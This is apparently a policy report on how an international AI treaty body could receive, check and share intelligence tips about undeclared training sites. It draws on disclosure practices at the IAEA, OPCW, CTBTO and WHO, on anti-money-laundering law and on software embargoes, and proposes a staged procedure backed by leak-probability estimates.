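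Parties may take protective actions only as a last resort, and must keep them proportionate, limit harm to civilians and stop when the threat is over. Parties must not use these actions to seize territory or change a government. Except in emergencies, they should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. A party that attacks must publish a statement of its purpose and targets, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

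These limits mostly depend on the attacker's honesty. Neither draft defines credible evidence, requires an inspection first, or makes the attacker show anyone its evidence before it acts. The public statement need not include it either. A could therefore collect the intelligence on B's building, judge it credible, declare an emergency and bomb the building without telling the treaty body anything. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets the article's requirements.

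The earlier example of 1,000 buildings shows how dangerous a loose standard would be. If one tip counted as credible evidence, 76 per cent of attacks would hit buildings that concealed no violation. If A waited for a second, independent tip, the figure would still be about 35 per cent. A second tip would offer little protection if A had invented its own tip or if both came from the same exile.

Reviewing an attack afterwards can't restore the building, and under the November agreement the United States or China could block a finding against its own attack. The September treaty's review is better because no single government has a veto and the council must report to all the parties.

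Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that states will use force against a serious threat whether or not a treaty mentions it. Writing it down makes the threat of force clearer to potential violators and allows the treaty to set limits. They also hope that the short deadlines elsewhere in the agreement will persuade states to wait for a ruling. If a secret project might kill everyone, a government may reasonably act on evidence that wouldn't convince a court. States also do use force without a treaty's authorization, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iran.

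But in two of the precedents they cite, attacks that may have destroyed equipment also left inspectors knowing less about what remained. After the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, Iraq kept inspectors out for nearly four years. Iran still hasn't let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025.

The article also changes the risks of complying, because a country that declares its data centres, admits inspectors and answers questions gives other governments information they could later use to attack it. Countries with nuclear weapons can probably deter such an attack. Other countries rely partly on the treaty body's confidentiality for their defence, so they may want stronger guarantees about who can see their data before they declare anything.

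Governments could reduce the danger by requiring any government planning an attack to show its evidence to the council first. It would also have to request an inspection, unless the delay would let the suspect finish a prohibited model. A dishonest government could still claim that there was no time for an inspection, but it would have to make that claim to other governments before attacking, and some of them might have satellite images that disproved it.

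## How existing institutions decide whom to tell

Several international organisations already hold information that could embarrass a member government or spoil an investigation, so they have had to decide who may see it. The IAEA and the OPCW check compliance with treaties on nuclear material and chemical weapons, and a third organisation monitors for nuclear test explosions. The World Health Organization (WHO) collects reports of disease outbreaks, which governments sometimes want to keep quiet. Banks and software companies also have long experience of keeping warnings from the wrong people, because a money launderer or hacker who learns of one too early can act within hours.

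| Institution or rule | Who hears first | When others hear | What stays back | Penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Staff, then the suspected state | When the director general reports to the board | Industrial secrets, often the supplier's name | Discipline of staff |
| OPCW, challenge inspections | Staff, the council and the suspected state | When the final inspection report goes to all members | Classified details, from the public | Discipline of staff, who may lose legal immunity |
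| Test-ban organisation | All signatories together | The public gets only selected data | Little, from members | Matters less, since members have the data |
| WHO | Staff and the affected country | When an outbreak meets a condition in Article 11 | The country's own report, until then | None for governments |
| British law on suspicious transactions | The National Crime Agency | When investigators act | The report's existence, from the customer | Up to two years in prison |
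| Software makers | The maker, then selected companies | When a fix is ready | Technical details, until then | Exclusion from later warnings |

### Findings for a board, details for the staff

The IAEA's statute bars its director general and staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work. The agency's standard inspection agreement is stricter, and forbids it to pass what it learns in a country to any state, organisation or person except its own board and the employees who need it for their duties. In 2021 the Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna quoted both provisions in a formal note. A state under suspicion values such promises as much as an informant does, because they also cover what inspectors see inside its buildings.

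If a state regards a facility's design as particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to read the plans on the state's premises, so the documents never have to leave the country. In the United States, the NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear power, lets companies ask for extra protection for commercially sensitive documents. A company has to identify the document and give full reasons, and the NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with inspectors. A similar rule would let inspectors study B's training code without taking a copy home.

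The IAEA treats a tip as "third-party information", which states and organisations provide voluntarily. According to the agency's *Information collection and evaluation*, such information is a very small part of what it knows about a country. Staff validate the tip, compare it with their other evidence and raise any questions with the country concerned. So the suspected country is normally the first government to hear about the tip, apart from any government that supplied it.

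The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires inspectors to report any finding of non-compliance to the director general, who must send the report to the board of 35 governments. If the board agrees that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it must inform all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Under these rules, a director general cannot shelve a finding to protect an ally, but still has a good deal of influence over when a suspicion becomes a finding.

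The rule has done little to keep the agency's conclusions secret, as the same-day leak of November's report on Iran showed. The agency can discipline an employee who leaks, but its agreements set no penalty for a government whose diplomat hands a report to a journalist. Its official publications, meanwhile, can be surprisingly uninformative. The public statement on its work in 2019 didn't name Libya, then in a civil war, as a country for which the agency could no longer draw its most favourable conclusion. Readers could tell that a country had lost that conclusion only because the number of countries with it had fallen by one.

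A report is harder to keep secret the more governments receive it. Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it before inspectors arrive, whatever the others do. The chance of a leak would then be 14 per cent with 15 recipients, 30 per cent with 35, and 86 per cent with 193, the membership of the OPCW. Governments aren't all equally likely to leak, though, and one close ally of B's on a small council may be a greater risk than a hundred indifferent states.

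Questioning a suspect early is less likely to lead to the loss of evidence for the IAEA than for an AI treaty body, because uranium particles are harder to get rid of than computer files.

### Classified reports that every member can read

The OPCW shares a good deal of information with its members despite the risk of leaks. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex requires the organisation to give all members the data they need to be assured that others are complying, including national declarations and general reports on the results of inspections. The annex restricts public release much more tightly. The organisation may publish general information only if its members decide to, and anything else only if the state concerned consents.

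Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) grade sensitive documents as restricted, protected or highly protected. Member governments promise to handle each document according to its grade and must explain how they do so if asked. A high grade doesn't necessarily mean that few people can read a document. The OPCW sent its classified report on the Novichok used in Salisbury to every member, including Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack.

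The rules for a challenge inspection are designed to give the suspected state little warning. A member sends its request to the director general and the 41-member council at the same time. The director general must tell the suspected state at least 12 hours before inspectors reach its border. The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so the suspected state would need 31 votes. Under the September 2025 AI draft, by contrast, the accuser has to win the votes for an inspection. After a challenge inspection, the inspectors' final report goes to all members, including those that had no part in the decision.

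However, the host has up to 108 hours after the team reaches its border to let them into the site. With the 12 hours' notice, that makes five days. A chemical plant is hard to dismantle in five days, and residues may remain in its pipes. In the same five days, B's chips could perform 86 per cent of the calculations needed to reach the limit in the MIRI drafts.

Nobody knows how well the procedure would work, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. One likely reason is that a request amounts to a formal accusation, which would embarrass the accuser if inspectors found nothing.

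The annex is unusually detailed about leaks. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The director general must investigate a suspected breach and punish the staff responsible. In serious cases, the director general may also lift their immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission hears disputes between a government and the organisation.

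A leak in 2019 severely tested these rules. That March, the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma. Leaked internal documents then showed that some of its experts had disagreed, and Russia used the documents to attack the report. An official inquiry concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations. Because they had already left, the organisation had limited power to discipline them. Their supporters regarded them as whistleblowers, but the director general rejected that description.

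A treaty body that publishes only an agreed conclusion will probably have the same trouble if its experts disagree about B's building. It could avoid some of that trouble by giving the parties both the majority and dissenting views. This would make the finding look weaker, but not as weak as a leak would.

Secrecy agreements also don't stop outsiders from stealing information. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The boot of their car contained equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. Russia denied that they had been spying.

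### Giving every member the raw data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty avoids many of these problems by giving members nearly all the monitoring data. It opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A preparatory organisation already runs more than 300 monitoring facilities. They detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases.

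All signatories, whether or not they have ratified, can get both the raw data and the organisation's analysis, so no director can hold back an inconvenient recording. Staff sort the signals and issue bulletins that list likely events. But the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement about what an event was to the states, so staff never have to accuse a country of testing a weapon.

When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in February 2013, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) gave the treaty's signatories the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. Sharing the data did not expose any spy or satellite, and any government with a competent seismologist could check it. Governments without one have to rely on the CTBTO's bulletins or on a friendly government's interpretation.

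Data sharing still depends on the countries that host the sensors. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site near Nyonoksa in August 2019, four of Russia's radiation monitoring stations stopped transmitting within days. A Russian official pointed out that sending the data was voluntary. At least two of the stations soon resumed transmitting and sent the missing data, and the explosion wasn't a nuclear test. But a host that can switch off a sensor can also withhold the one recording that other governments want, although they will at least see that data are missing.

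If the treaty enters into force, a party will be able to request an on-site inspection using the network's data, its national technical means, or both. The party must have collected its own information in a way consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, which would probably rule out stolen documents like the archive Israel took from Iran. The director general has to pass the request to the suspected state within six hours. An inspection needs 30 of the council's 51 votes, and the team must arrive within six days of the request.

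This would be far too slow for B's building. Between learning of the request and the deadline for the team's arrival, B's chips could do 99 per cent of the work needed to reach 10^24 FLOP. It is less of a problem for a nuclear test, because the explosion has already happened and the hole in the ground isn't going anywhere. (Some of the radioactive gases that would prove it was nuclear do decay within days or weeks, which is why there is a deadline at all.)

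A bigger difference is that a training run, unlike an underground explosion, doesn't send a signal across borders. An AI treaty body could give all parties the readings from sensors in declared data centres and let them draw their own conclusions, provided the readings didn't reveal too much about where the best chips were. But those readings wouldn't cover B's undeclared building.

### Conditions for warning other countries

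WHO has the most explicit rule about when to tell other governments something that one of them would rather keep quiet. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require a government to notify WHO of a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Article 11 covers passing that information on to other governments.

The general rule is that WHO sends all countries, in confidence and as soon as possible, whatever they need to respond to a health risk. But if the information came from the affected country's own notification, WHO has to keep it from most other governments until that country agrees or one of these conditions applies:

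- WHO has declared the event a public health emergency of international concern.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries.
- Control measures are unlikely to stop the spread, or the country lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- So much international travel or trade may be affected that other countries need to act immediately.

WHO must consult the affected country before it tells the others, but doesn't need its consent. Under Article 10, if a country refuses WHO's offer of help in assessing an outbreak, WHO may share the information it has when the risk is serious enough. This resembles the rule that B's refusal to admit inspectors could be announced, except that WHO can also release the underlying information.

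WHO can also act on tips from doctors, journalists or other governments, but it must first ask the country concerned to verify them. The Regulations let it keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified". That rule is nearly the opposite of originator control, and an intelligence service would find it unacceptable.

The coronavirus pandemic tested these arrangements. WHO picked up reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day. The Regulations give a country 24 hours for a first reply, but China did not provide information until 3 January. WHO alerted other governments through a secure website on 5 January and declared an emergency on 30 January. According to recordings of internal meetings, described by the Associated Press in June 2020, WHO officials complained privately that China was telling them too little, but praised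 it in public to keep the information coming. One official said that China was giving them data 15 minutes before state television broadcast it.

In 2021, an independent panel that reviewed the pandemic concluded that the Regulations held WHO back more than they helped it act quickly. It recommended that WHO have the power to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval. Governments amended the Regulations in 2024 but didn't adopt that proposal.

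A state that shares information can suffer for it. In November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron. Within two days Britain, the United States and many European countries had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. A state that reports an accidental research discovery to an AI treaty body could also regret doing so if other parties responded by cutting off its supply of chips.

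Article 11's conditions are appealing for an AI treaty because they depend on how dangerous an event is and leave the director less room for favouritism. But WHO consults the affected country first, on the assumption that hearing about a problem will help the country deal with it. Warning a health ministry doesn't make the virus itself harder to detect, although the ministry may try to hide the patients. If B is cheating deliberately, a warning gives it time to clear its disks. Consulting the country first therefore suits accidents, and data centres that somebody may have forgotten to declare, much better than it suits a secret project.

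### Making it a crime to warn the suspect

Financial law, by contrast, can restrict who learns of a report. In Britain, a bank that suspects money laundering must report it to the National Crime Agency. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, an employee who then reveals the report in a way likely to prejudice an investigation commits an offence known as tipping off, which carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The act exempts some necessary disclosures, such as those to the bank's supervisory authority.

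American law is tougher. It forbids banks that report a suspicious transaction, and government officials who learn of the report, from telling anyone involved in the transaction. Deliberate violations can be punished with up to five years in prison. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, expects all countries to prohibit tipping off and to protect people who report suspicions in good faith.

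A bank's behaviour may still give the secret away. If it wants to complete a suspicious payment, it can ask the National Crime Agency for permission. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal blocks the payment for another 31 days, which a court can extend. Meanwhile, the bank has to avoid explaining the delay to the customer. Jayesh Shah, a businessman whose payments HSBC delayed in 2006 and 2007, sued the bank for more than $300 million in losses. He lost in 2012 because the judge accepted that the bank had genuinely been suspicious. An innocent customer may therefore lose money because of the secrecy without finding out what the bank suspected.

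The number of reports makes it harder for a customer to draw conclusions. American institutions filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year, and most never led to a prosecution. A treaty body might receive only a handful of tips a year, so any question it asked would stand out. If it asked questions only after a tip, B would know that somebody had reported it. The body could reduce this problem by asking routine questions as well. If it asked about 50 buildings a year and only five of those queries came from tips, B could infer only a 10 per cent chance that a tip had prompted any given query.

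Criminal penalties haven't prevented every leak. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and its partners published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on more than 2,100 secret reports from banks to the US Treasury. A Treasury official, Natalie Edwards, had given reports to a journalist and was later sentenced to six months in prison. The published reports described over $2 trillion in transactions, some dating from 1999. Most were too old for the leak to spoil an active investigation. They showed how often banks had reported suspicions and then kept moving the money. As with Douma, secrecy had protected the institutions from criticism as well as protecting their investigations.

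An AI treaty could require every party to make tipping off a crime in its own law. That might deter an engineer or a junior diplomat, but it would do little to stop a government from deliberately warning an ally, since no government is going to prosecute an official for following its orders. The offence would be even less suited to B's own officials, who may be able to read the file because B has a seat on the treaty body's council. A money launderer doesn't normally have a colleague at the National Crime Agency with that access. Investigators can also arrest a launderer and freeze the account. A treaty body can do neither, and usually has to question B to find out whether the intelligence is true.

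### Telling a trusted few first

Software companies face a harder version of the timing problem, because they need to tell thousands of customers about a flaw without telling hackers. The usual solution is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, and the two agree on a date to make it public. The maker prepares a fix, and selected companies may see the fix early so that they can protect their customers on the first day. Those companies are under an embargo, which is a promise to keep quiet until the fix comes out and everybody else learns of the flaw.

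Microsoft gives security companies advance details of flaws in its products through its Active Protections Program. In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents, and broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the American agency that designs and maintains nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed at least some of the attacks on hackers backed by the Chinese government, which denied involvement.

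Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft told the programme's members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempted attacks on 7 July. Some experts thought a member had probably misused the information. The timing is suggestive, but nobody has publicly shown that this happened. Microsoft said there were several theories and didn't reveal what its investigation found. Its earlier complaints were more definite. According to Claims Journal (2025), it accused a Chinese member in 2012 of breaking a non-disclosure agreement, and in 2021 it suspected at least two others of leaking flaws in its e-mail software.

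Microsoft responded by giving less information, and giving it later, to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to their government. These countries include China, where a 2021 law sets a deadline of 48 hours. These members no longer receive "proof of concept" code, which demonstrates an attack. They get a general written description when the fix comes out, whereas Chinese members previously had at least 24 hours' notice. Microsoft can also suspend or remove a member that breaks its contract.

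The rule is attractive because Microsoft only has to judge whether a recipient's legal duties make a leak likely, not prove that a particular company leaked. One drawback is that customers of honest Chinese security firms may get protection later. An AI treaty body couldn't adopt the test unchanged, because nearly all its recipients would be governments and the test would exclude them all. It would need another reason to give a party less information, such as the party's alliance with the suspect or its ability to copy the suspect's methods.

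### How the PHP secret got out

In October 2026, an embargo on two flaws in PHP failed shortly before it was due to end. PHP is a programming language used by roughly 70 per cent of websites, and the flaws could let an outsider run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the worse flaw to 2024, when developers saw signs of it but knew of no way to exploit it. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and another security company, Wiz, did so on 24 August.

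Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that the companies kept quiet because AI models can now turn a newly discovered flaw into an attack very quickly. They planned to get the fix to the largest web hosts and to software distributors, then release it to everybody at once. The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks.

On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' official identifiers began to circulate online. One forum user who posted them said a contact had told them there was no embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* adds that others were leaking too. The identifiers contained no technical details, but hackers learned from them that there were flaws to look for.

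Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread and revealed more about how the flaws worked. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the foundation thinks the leak sped up the development of attacks. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, but couldn't publish immediately because it was still packaging the fix.

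Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a distributor that had received the fix in advance, shipped it to its own users. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else waited for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing and thought Lorenc was wrong. Amazon has since said that it saw some attacks before the embargo ended, which helps Lorenc's case a little, but Chainguard had still decided on its own to end the embargo for everyone.

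Hackers noticed within hours. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that decoy servers recorded the first suspicious request at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about seven hours after the identifiers began to spread and 16 hours before the fix. The decoys couldn't show whether the attack would have worked. Hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution.

The expected wave of break-ins didn't come, and observers disagree about how well the process worked. Krazit thinks it broke down at the decisive moment. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, considers it a success because the embargo largely held and the biggest hosts had the fix in time. But he also credits luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted to what some called "Black October".

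Whittaker's judgement seems fair for software, where keeping a secret for ten weeks achieves most of its purpose even if it leaks in the final two days. It would not reassure an AI treaty body much, because B needs to hear only once, and a warning is most useful to B in the last two days before an inspection. The leaks are also discouraging because none of the known ones seems to have been malicious. One person didn't know there was an embargo, one company published the wrong file, and another thought the time for secrecy had passed. Penalties might have deterred Chainguard, but not the other two.

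Unlike a treaty body, software makers can also release a fix after a leak, and each server that installs it is safe from that attack, no matter how much the hackers know. But PHP's developers no longer support versions older than 8.2, and Greig cites an estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a fix. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November the developers had to correct an incomplete repair of the October flaws. Still, the damage from a leaked flaw shrinks with every update, whereas B can use a leaked tip to move its model to another building, and the treaty body would then need a new tip to find it.

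## A disclosure procedure for AI tips, step by step

A treaty body can't take back a tip that has leaked, so its members need to decide who will receive what information before the first tip arrives. None of the draft AI agreements contains a full procedure for this. The procedure below takes most of its parts from chemical and nuclear treaties, American intelligence rules and the MIRI drafts. The order of the steps and any safeguards or time limits without a named source are this report's own, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

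The procedure is meant for suspected deliberate cheating. If B probably just forgot to declare a building, the treaty body can ask B about it.

### Taking in and checking the tip

When A's images of B's building arrive, the staff first write down A's conditions. A might let inspectors use the coordinates but forbid anyone outside the treaty body to see the images. This is the originator control that Scher and colleagues suggest, and it should make A more willing to send the images. But it also creates a risk that A could stop the inquiry by withdrawing its consent, for example if its relations with B improved. The conditions should therefore cover only A's own material, so that the treaty body can still use whatever C or the inspectors find. They should also lapse on an agreed date unless A gives reasons to renew them. For this step to work, the November 2025 draft would have to drop its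 unfiltered sharing with the United States and China.

The staff then check whether the tip is credible and whether any second tip is independent of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, which the staff could use as a checklist. Three rely on equipment in or around the chips, and B's undeclared building has no such equipment. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find national intelligence harder to verify, and that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

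Checking protects B from a false accusation, but every question the staff ask reveals the treaty body's interest to someone, and the chips keep running while they check. A 24-hour limit seems reasonable. If the staff still have only one tip by then, the chance of a violation might be 24 per cent, as in the earlier example of 1,000 buildings. That is too low for an announcement naming B, but it could justify an inspection, even though about three in four such inspections would find nothing wrong. Both the September draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the November draft allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which leaves room for some false alarms.

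Before passing the tip on, the staff write a version that leaves out how A got it. American intelligence agencies call this a tearline. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the office that oversees those agencies, requires a tearline to give the substance of a secret report without identifying sensitive sources or methods, and to match the original's facts and judgements. Whoever requests a tearline may propose wording to suit a particular reader, but the agency that wrote the report must approve it. Agencies generally have seven days to answer a request, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent. For unevaluated threats inside the United States, the tearline must label the source "potentially credible" or "undetermined", and if the agency later changes its assessment of a source, it must tell the recipients.

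A tearline about B might read: "An industrial building in eastern B may contain several thousand undeclared chips. The source is potentially credible." This wouldn't reveal how faint a heat signal A can detect. But a short summary can make weak evidence look strong, and A has some control over the wording. Two staff members who have read the original but did not write the summary could certify that it is fair and record any disagreement.

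If the tip contains a training method, only a few isolated specialists should see that part. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that all sides have inspected and trust, where computers could analyse secret material without exposing it. Specialists could test B's method there and report only whether it broke the treaty. They think such a centre could help verify rules on data centres within a few years, given a serious effort. An early treaty would have to use guarded rooms instead. Either way, the method is less likely to spread, but the parties depend on a handful of specialists whose mistakes few others could catch.

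### Deciding on an inspection

B should have no part in deciding whether to inspect B. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars both the accuser and the accused from voting on whether to stop a challenge inspection. The MIRI drafts don't include this rule, although the November draft models its inspections on that treaty.

The change would be easy in the September draft. If A and B both sat on the 15-member council, the other 13 members would decide. The required majority should then fall from eight votes to seven, because otherwise B's exclusion would make an inspection harder to approve. But in the November draft, if the United States accused China, excluding both would leave nobody on the council. The treaty body could instead draw a panel of, say, three other parties by lot for each case. The two powers would probably reject this, and without it the procedure would work only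 for tips about other countries.

Excluding B makes it harder for B to block the inspection or get an early warning. But it may leave nobody present who knows enough about B to spot an innocent explanation, and a panel drawn by lot could consist of B's rivals. B should be able to challenge the panel's impartiality afterwards.

Even if B is excluded, its friends could warn it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the treaty's technical annex, addresses this by letting the accuser withhold the site's location at first. The request must name the country and describe the site's size and type. The director general needs the location only in time to give the suspected state 12 hours' notice, and tells the council and the suspect at the same time. Until then, a council member friendly to B could warn it that an inspection was coming, but not where.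 This works well if B has several secret sites, but if it has only one, it will know which to clear.

The annex also bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. An AI treaty could copy this rule. The MIRI drafts instead have both states approve the inspectors, which would reveal to B who had accused it.

While the panel decides, the staff collect evidence that B can't alter, such as foreign sales records and satellite images. Evidence inside the building is harder to protect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave a site no later than 12 hours after inspectors reach the border. Once at the site, inspectors may examine departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. That is reasonable for drums of chemicals, but somebody could leave with an AI model on a drive in their pocket. The MIRI drafts sensibly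 let officials search people too.

The convention also lets the host log off its computers to protect unrelated secrets. An AI treaty would need a different rule, because the inspectors would be at B's building to examine the computers. B might have to leave them running while inspectors copied the activity logs into sealed storage. Securing evidence in these ways makes a warning less useful to B, but it can expose B's legitimate secrets to foreigners, and B still gets a warning when officials gather at the gate.

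### Telling the parties and hearing the suspect

Thurnherr uses three tiers of sensitivity to sort what AI safety institutes might exchange. Tips also need a timetable, because B's address is very sensitive before the inspection and much less so once inspectors are inside. The times in this example are illustrative.

| Time since A's images arrived | Event | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | Staff record A's conditions | A few staff see the images |
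| 0–24 hours | Staff check the tip and write a tearline | C learns that the treaty body wants delivery records |
| 24–36 hours | The panel votes | The panel learns the country and the strength of the evidence |
| 48 hours | The treaty body calls the inspection | B and the panel learn the address |
| 72 hours | Inspectors enter or B refuses | All parties learn which |
| 14 days | Inspectors report and B replies | All parties receive both, without A's images |
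| 30 days | Reviewers finish their work | All parties learn of any mistake or abuse |

Even this schedule may be too slow. In 72 hours, B's chips could do 52 per cent of the calculations needed to reach the MIRI drafts' limit if they ran at the slower speed used earlier, and 130 per cent if they ran at the faster one.

The treaty body could inspect a declared data centre without notice. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, allows some routine inspections without warning, on the principle of random sampling. Like routine questions, random visits would help hide that the body had received a tip. They wouldn't help with B's undeclared building, because the MIRI drafts allow challenge inspections only on credible information.

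Telling most parties late reduces the risk of leaks, and the risk that some parties violate the treaty in response to a false tip. But it gives the few governments that hear early an advantage. One of them could quietly prepare its own training run, and the others may resent finding out last. The treaty should therefore set the time when all parties are told. If B refuses entry, they should be told that at 72 hours too, so that the director can't hide the refusal while negotiating with B.

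B also needs a chance to explain itself. According to NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a guide from the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA has to let a state clarify matters or answer questions, and give it the results. Inspectors at B's building should ask for a written account of what the building is for before showing B any evidence, because otherwise B could fit its story to what they already know. Hearing B's explanation limits the harm from honest mistakes, but B will still learn something from the questions. By this stage that mainly endangers later monitoring, since the inspectors have already secured what they can.

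The inspectors' final report under the Chemical Weapons Convention also assesses how well the host cooperated, and all members then receive the views of both the accuser and the accused. The council must consider whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs. An AI treaty should reserve such penalties for accusers who knew the tip was false or were careless with it. Otherwise, a small country acting in good faith might not share uncertain evidence.

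The convention allows a member whose doubts remain after 60 days to request a special session of all the members. B's chips could complete about ten prohibited runs in that time, so the deadlines in the table are shorter. Where time allows, sanctions should wait for the reviewers. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

The reviewers should be people who did not handle the tip. They should also look at tips that the treaty body shelved, because a director could protect an ally by shelving a tip, which would leave no inspection report to question. On the review date, the parties would receive a summary of each case unless the reviewers voted to delay it, for example because an informant was still in B. Disclosure by default limits favouritism, but the treaty body might have to disclose a case at a bad time. If the reviewers can extend the delay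 too easily, they may also keep extending it indefinitely.

### How many parties to tell before the inspection

Suppose each party that hears before the inspection has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the tip to B, whatever the others do. The inspection succeeds 80 per cent of the time without a leak and 20 per cent of the time with one. If n parties hear first, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times, and the inspection succeeds with probability

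0.2 + 0.6 × 0.98^n.

Two is the size of the council that MIRI currently proposes, and 15 is the size in the September draft.

| Parties told first | Chance of no leak | Success, basic case | Success, outside records collected first | Success, tip too vague for two parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 78% | 79% | 49% |
| 15 | 74% | 64% | 72% | 64% |
| 100 | 13% | 28% | 54% | 28% |

In the basic case, telling 100 parties at once lowers the chance of a successful inspection by 50 percentage points compared with telling two. Telling two beforehand and the other 98 once the inspectors are inside keeps that chance at 78 per cent, because the later recipients can't spoil that inspection.

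The fourth column shows the case where the treaty body has already gathered foreign sales records and satellite images, which raise the chance of success after a leak from 20 to 50 per cent. Secrecy then matters less, but the ranking stays the same.

Extra recipients can change the ranking if they bring evidence. The last column assumes that A's tip identifies only the right district, so an inspection that relies on two parties succeeds half the time even without a leak. If a larger group can find the building and bring that figure back to 80 per cent, telling 15 parties is better than telling two. But if only C has the delivery address, telling C as the third recipient gives a 76 per cent chance of success, which is better than telling either two or 15. The treaty body should therefore look for the party with the missing record before it tells the whole group. When two parties already have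 a good tip, telling the other 13 is rarely worth the risk, because they would have to raise the chance of success without a leak from 80 to about 98 per cent to break even.

Delay can change the ranking too. Suppose B's model is already breaking into foreign computer networks, and any party can defend itself if warned in time. If a successful inspection is worth 100 points and each party's early warning is worth one, telling two parties is worth about 80 points, telling 15 about 79, and telling all 100 about 128. If each warning is worth only a quarter of a point, the totals are 78, 68 and 53, and telling two is best again. Telling all 100 becomes the best option when each warning is worth more than about half a point.

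Telling 15 parties is never the best option in this example, however valuable a warning is, because the first recipients do the most damage to secrecy. Secrecy falls by about one point per extra party between two and 15, but by only about 0.4 between 15 and 100, because there is already a fair chance that the secret has leaked. A medium-sized council therefore makes sense only if its members contribute something that other parties don't, such as evidence or the votes needed for an inspection.

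A slow inspection hurts larger groups more. If the wait doubled, giving each party twice as long to leak, the chance of success would fall from 78 to 75 per cent with two parties, but from 64 to 53 per cent with 15.

The 2 per cent is invented, and real governments differ a great deal in how likely they are to warn B. One ally of B's with a 50 per cent chance of warning it adds as much risk as 34 ordinary recipients. If B itself is among the recipients, the chance of success is 20 per cent however discreet the rest are. Leaks aren't independent either, because a hacker needs to break into a system that all the parties share only once. The choice of recipients may therefore matter more than their number.

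### Fixing a statement before revealing it

A cryptographic commitment, like a sealed envelope, lets someone fix a statement now and reveal it later, and lets others check that it hasn't changed. The usual tool is a hash function, a program that turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice work back from the string to the file or find two files that produce the same string.

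In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten apply this to North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites before disarmament began, but North Korea feared the list would be used as a set of targets. Under their scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it one site at a time.

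In the example, a grid of 151,200 points covers North Korea. For each point, North Korea writes an entry that either describes a site or says there is none. It hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single string remains. It publishes only that string. To reveal one site later, it shows the entry and 18 other hashes, one for each round of pairing. Anyone can then recompute the published string and confirm that the entry was there from the beginning, without learning about any other site.

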